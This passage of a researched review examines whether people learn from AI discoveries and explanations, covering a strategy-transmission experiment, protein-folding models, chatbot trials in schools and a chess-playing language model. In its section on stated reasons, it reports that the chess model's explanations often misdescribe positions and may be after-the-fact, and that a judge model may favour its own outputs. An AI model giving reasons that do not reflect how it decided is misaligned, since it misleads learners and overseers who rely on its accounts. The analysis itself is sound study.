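The experiment shows that people can preserve a machine's strategy, but not how often real strategies would meet the conditions for doing so. The pilots suggest that few might, since small changes made this one too easy to find or too hard to learn. The main experiment also didn't test the conditions separately, because all 15 populations with machines had the same task and saw scores. Thompson and colleagues provide better evidence that seeing who does well matters, because they compared populations with and without that information.

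Learners also had an unusual amount of help. They saw an accurate score for everyone they might learn from, which is rare outside the laboratory. An investment strategy, for example, can look good for years because of luck. Learners also repeated the moves with a penalty for each mistake, which was much like training with a tutor. Each person finished in about 14 minutes, so although the strategy passed through many people, nobody had to remember it for long.

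People didn't have to judge when the strategy applied. The researchers removed the 9% of networks in which avoiding losses worked better than seeking them, because such networks had confused people in a pilot study. A study that included some of these networks, with a visible clue to each network's type, would test whether people pass on an understanding of the strategy or only a habit of taking losses.

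Letting people pass on their written advice would also be useful. In the 2021 study *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, people learned simple video games and edited a written message for the next player, and later generations could continue where earlier ones had stopped. Thompson and colleagues found that demonstrations helped most in passing on complicated sorting methods, but written descriptions helped too. One sentence about accepting three losses might have preserved the strategy in some of the six populations that lost it.

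The claim that people could not find the strategy themselves holds only for the short time they had. In He and Lieder's planning game, many people found the best strategy only after long practice. Here, people increasingly avoided losses over six rounds, which suggests that a little more practice would not have helped, but this is little evidence of what they would do after a hundred rounds.

### AlphaFold's predictions without its intuition

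Brinkmann and colleagues contrast Go with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold does this far better than people can, but it has not given biologists a new intuition for how proteins fold. The researchers place it among machine discoveries that people can neither learn nor preserve.

AlphaFold may not contain a strategy in a form that people could use. It does not explicitly derive a protein's structure from a compact theory of folding, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out. According to *When artificial intelligence meets protein research*, there is still no comprehensive theory based on physical principles. *AlphaInterp*, a study of the newer AlphaFold 3, raises the question of whether the program has learned such principles or mostly matches patterns from its training examples.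 If it mostly matches patterns, biologists may have no general rule to learn from it.

But people may still be able to learn this knowledge. *Two Stages of Folding* (2026) compares three other folding programs and finds that they organise the work similarly, although their designs and training differ. In a later stage, the programs build something like a map of the distances between parts of the protein. By altering this map, the researchers could make a program bring particular parts into contact. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) breaks one of these programs, ESMFold, into named concepts and traces how they affect one another. Known biochemistry supports about 73% of the links between concepts. The others could be mistakes or something biologists don't know yet, and only the second kind would be worth teaching.

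Even a teachable idea might not spread, because biologists can run the program whenever they need a structure. Thomas Eisenmann, a lead author on the network experiment, argues in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026) that machine discoveries can help people develop new skills instead of making them more dependent, provided that people can understand them. The experiment supports the claim about new skills, but its participants had to learn the strategy to earn a high score because they could not ask a machine to choose their moves. People who can keep using the machine may never need to learn its strategy.

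## Whether explanations from language models teach or create dependence

Researchers worded the spider game's flowcharts by hand and revised them after trying them out on people. A language model can now write an explanation of almost anything in seconds and answer questions about it. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports an early test in which 274 people worked on algebra or statistics with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but the two groups that got hints did not differ significantly from each other.

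Language models make it much easier to put a strategy into words. People can also use them during the task, so someone who asks a chatbot at every step may produce better work without getting better at the task.

### Taking the help away

To separate learning from assistance, researchers can compare people who had help with people who didn't, once during the help and once after it has ended:

assistance = score with help − score of people working without it

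learning = later score without help − later score of people who never had it

If the second figure is positive, people learned from the help. If it is zero, the help improved their work but not their skill. A negative figure means dependence, because people do worse alone than if they had never had the help.

A fall in scores when help ends is not enough to show dependence. *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) describes a course at Brown University that nominally banned AI, where students averaged 96% on a take-home exam and 49% on an in-person final. Many had probably used AI on the take-home exam. But the exams were different, many students dropped the course between them, and nobody knows how the class would have done if AI had not existed.

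People can become dependent by never acquiring a skill or by losing one they had. Experiments mostly cover the first case, since an expert's skills may take years to fade. Evidence of loss comes mainly from older kinds of automation. When an accounting system was discontinued, for example, its users turned out to have lost their skills. The US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended that pilots use autopilot less so they can still fly safely when it fails.

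### A chatbot in mathematics lessons

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known test of what happens when help is withdrawn. In the autumn of 2023, the researchers ran four 90-minute sessions with nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes at a high school in Turkey. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without books or computers. Every exam problem was very similar to one of the practice problems.

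The classes differed only in the help they had during practice. One group used their books and notes. A second group also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, which was given the current problem and instructions to help solve it. A third group had a tutor version of the chatbot. Teachers had supplied this version with the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem, and it had instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

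These scores combine the averages of the students without AI with the researchers' estimates of each chatbot's effect:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor version | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by almost half but lowered exam scores by 17% (5.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points). The hints in the tutor version prevented this harm, but students learned no more with them than with a textbook in the same time. Students with the tutor version did more than twice as well in practice as those with only books, but no better in the exam.

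Students did not notice any of this. Those who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor version thought it had significantly improved their exam performance. Both chatbots also narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but not in the exam.

The plain chatbot could have done harm by teaching students wrong methods or by sparing them the effort of thinking. The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* tests both possibilities. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", so the researchers asked the chatbot that question ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right only 51% of the time. On problems where it often made mistakes in reasoning, students did much worse in practice but hardly any worse on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly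 used the chatbot as a "crutch".

That is probably right. The estimates imply that a chatbot that never made mistakes would still have lowered exam scores by 3.5 points, about two thirds of the total harm, but they are too uncertain to rule out no effect. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did, which should reduce the harm from wrong answers but also makes copying more rewarding.

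### Explaining the likely mistake

Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina, in which AI recommendations with explanations did not improve people's own decisions, even though the explanations contained facts they could have learned. People did learn when they got only an explanation and had to decide for themselves.

In the exercise experiment, by contrast, people learned even though they saw a recommendation, provided that the explanation compared it with a mistake they were likely to make. The program produced these explanations as follows:

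1. It scored each exercise by how well it suited the character's fitness, goals and preferences, using weights based on an expert's choices. It recommended the exercise with the highest score.
2. It scored the exercises again with weights based on laypeople's choices, to predict which wrong exercise a typical person would pick.
3. It compared the two exercises on each point, using the expert's weights, and dropped every point on which they were equal.
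4. GPT-4 turned the remaining points into sentences and added common knowledge, for example that cardio training helps with weight loss.

One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The explanation said that many people would choose resistance training for her, but that pilates was better because it does more for flexibility. The ordinary explanation justified pilates on every point, including that it suits her fitness level and takes place indoors. People who had thought of resistance training would have had to work out for themselves which point made pilates the better choice.

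The program may not need to predict the mistake. Another group read why the recommended exercise was better than a randomly chosen one and were right 41% of the time afterwards, compared with 47% for the group that read why it was better than the predicted mistake. A third group, who made their own choice first and then read why the recommendation was better, were right 43% of the time. Neither figure is significantly lower than 47%, and much of the benefit may therefore come from comparing any two reasonable options.

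The researchers also removed people who had been right less than 20% of the time, but only from the groups that had AI help. This makes those groups look better compared with people who worked alone. The exclusion matters less for comparisons between kinds of explanation, because the same rule applied to all of them. The final test came immediately after training, so the experiment does not show how long the improvement lasted.

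As at the Turkish school, people were poor judges of what they had learned. How competent they felt did not correlate with how much they had improved, and those who enjoyed the task more had learned very slightly less. A company could easily be wrong about whether its chatbot teaches users anything if it relies on their satisfaction to find out.

### Larger trials and longer delays

Research on AI in education has grown quickly, but most of it cannot separate cause from effect. For the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review published in November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues drew on a collection of 1,686 papers. They found 52 with strong evidence about causes, 42 of them on tools for students. These are some of the trials they describe:

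| Participants | AI help | Result, compared with people without it |
|---|---|---|
| 211 US undergraduates | Free use of AI while studying an unfamiliar topic | Better knowledge immediately and a week later |
| 85 Brazilian undergraduates | ChatGPT for preparing a presentation | Worse understanding 45 days later |
| 344 pupils in England | A chatbot instead of note-taking while reading | Worse understanding and memory of the texts |
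| 6,997 US middle-school pupils | Hints and explanations during mathematics practice | No overall difference in a later test |
| 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone | A tutor in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks | Scores 0.26 standard deviations higher |

Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help students learn when they use it to understand something than when they have it do the work, although neither use has consistent effects. Similarly, in the trial with 211 undergraduates, the gains lasted better among students who mainly asked for explanations than among those who mainly had AI draft their essays. But the students chose how to use AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the topic.

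Study time could also explain some of the harm. The Brazilian students with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on their presentations, and the others spent 5.8. The ChatGPT group may have learned less simply because they finished sooner. If so, a student who used the saved time to study something else might lose nothing overall.

The gain in Sierra Leone came from more than the AI. Teachers set the goals, pupils worked in pairs and the class discussed the results, while the comparison group had ordinary lessons. In the American middle schools, adding the AI tutor to an existing practice program slowed pupils down, and they completed fewer questions. The tutor improved their results on one practised question, and only if they had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

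In a trial with 199 US college students, those who got the answer and an explanation straight away did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. This seems to contradict the Turkish result, but the college students were getting feedback on their work, whereas the Turkish students could ask for the answer before trying. So making people try first may matter more than withholding the answer. A trial with 97 graduate students tested this more directly by letting some of them see AI hints only after they had written their own, and found no significant difference in learning.

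Most students use AI without a researcher designing the help it gives. One study in the review covers 3.2 million interactions with an American mathematics program before and after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that students could easily paste into a chatbot with problems about graphs, which they could not. After the release, older students spent less time on the pasteable problems when unsupervised. On supervised questions, their odds of answering pasteable problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. For a student who used to get 75% right, that would mean a fall to 69%. The study was not a randomised experiment, but it is good evidence about ordinary use because other changes in schools should have affected both kinds of problem.

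An AI tutor can also do harm by replacing other ways of learning. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, discusses a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a large US public university. Students in sections with access to an AI tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students in other sections of the same course, and their participation on the course website was 0.90 standard deviations lower. The losses seemed to be greater for students whose parents had not been to college. Final grades can include coursework as well as exams, so part of the grade difference may reflect missed work rather than weaker skills.

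Deming had expected AI to harm learning but became more optimistic after reading 75 studies. Deming counted 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or finding no effect, and 10 as negative. To check whether researchers were hiding bad results, Deming looked at the 14 studies whose authors had definitely registered their plans in advance. Nine were positive, about the same share as in the whole set. This is only mildly reassuring, because with 14 studies the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 87%, and the check cannot show how many registered studies never came out.

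Meta-analyses have not settled whether explanations from language models teach people or make them dependent. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit that found serious flaws in meta-analyses of AI in education, all of which had reached positive conclusions. Few trials have tested people more than a week after the help ended, so there is little evidence that it either builds or weakens lasting skill.

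### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

These trials covered material that people already understood. The Turkish teachers could write the correct solution into the chatbot's instructions, but nobody can do that for a strategy that only a machine has. The model then has to generate the explanation itself, and that explanation may have little to do with how it reached its decision.

Chess is a good place to look for such cases because strong programs can check both the moves and the reasons. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a small language model to a chess network that plays extremely well but cannot explain its moves. In each round of training, the combined model, QUEEN, picked three promising moves in a position and explained the position each would lead to. Another language model merged these explanations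 into an account of why one move was best, and QUEEN learned to write that account directly. Over seven rounds, its rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697, close to the 2,730 of a typical grandmaster in fast online games.

QUEEN's explanations are weaker than its moves. In ordinary positions, its recommended move was a serious mistake only 3% of the time, but the line of play it gave to support the move contained a serious mistake 33% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as judge, scored QUEEN's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts and its own explanations 3.61, although Sol plays more than 600 rating points worse than QUEEN. Sol may have scored its own explanations higher because of their style, but Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that QUEEN sometimes describes patterns that are not on the board.

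They also checked whether QUEEN just copies the chess network's move and adds a reason afterwards. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, QUEEN chose a different move from the network 54% of the time. This makes simple copying unlikely, but it is weak evidence that the stated reasons produced the choice, because small random differences could lead to just as much disagreement when several moves are almost equally good.

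In the researchers' shortened example, QUEEN gives its move before most of its reasons. Language models write from left to right, so the reasons written after the move cannot have caused it, though the same internal calculations may have produced both. A better test would have the model write its reasons first. Researchers could then change one of them, for instance by deleting a threat, and see whether the model chooses a different move.

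Bhaskar and colleagues did not test whether people learn from these explanations. Dharna and colleagues cite similar work on Go, *Mixing expert knowledge* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), as an example of strong play combined with explanations in English. To find out whether such models teach, researchers could have some players study positions with only the moves and others study the same positions with the moves and explanations, then test both groups on new positions without the model.

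### Learning from a wrong reason

An explanation can give a correct reason for a choice even if that reason played no part in the model's recommendation. The exercise experiment happened to include such cases. In 4 of the 14 rounds with help, the researchers made the simulated AI recommend the wrong exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose. The explanation still used the expert's weights, so it did not reflect why the program had picked that exercise. People often followed the bad advice, but those who read about likely mistakes still improved overall, although they might have learned more without the misleading explanations.

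A reason that misdescribes the task is more dangerous, because it can teach people what to do in the task they practised while making it harder for them to see when to stop doing it. Suppose a chatbot tells players of the spider game to check the end points first because they usually hold gains. The advice is good when the largest amounts are at the end, but the true reason is that the amounts there vary most. A player who believes the false reason will do well until the large amounts move next to the start, and will then have no reason to look there.

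This would be easy to test. Three groups could learn the same rule, one with the true reason, one with a plausible false reason and one with no reason, and then play both versions of the game alone. If the groups' results differed only in the second version, testing people on the task they practised would be a poor way to check a chatbot's explanations. Experts can often catch a false reason, as a grandmaster would if QUEEN described a threat that wasn't there. Beginners, who are the most likely to ask for an explanation, usually can't.

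Mathematicians have had to turn machine results into usable ideas throughout 2026. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed, is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Mathematicians can therefore accept the result without an explanation, but they need one to use the idea behind it elsewhere. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which refutes two standard assumptions about how long certain computations must take. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams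 simplified and strengthened it. That they could strengthen the proof is good evidence that they understood it, unless AI did that part too.
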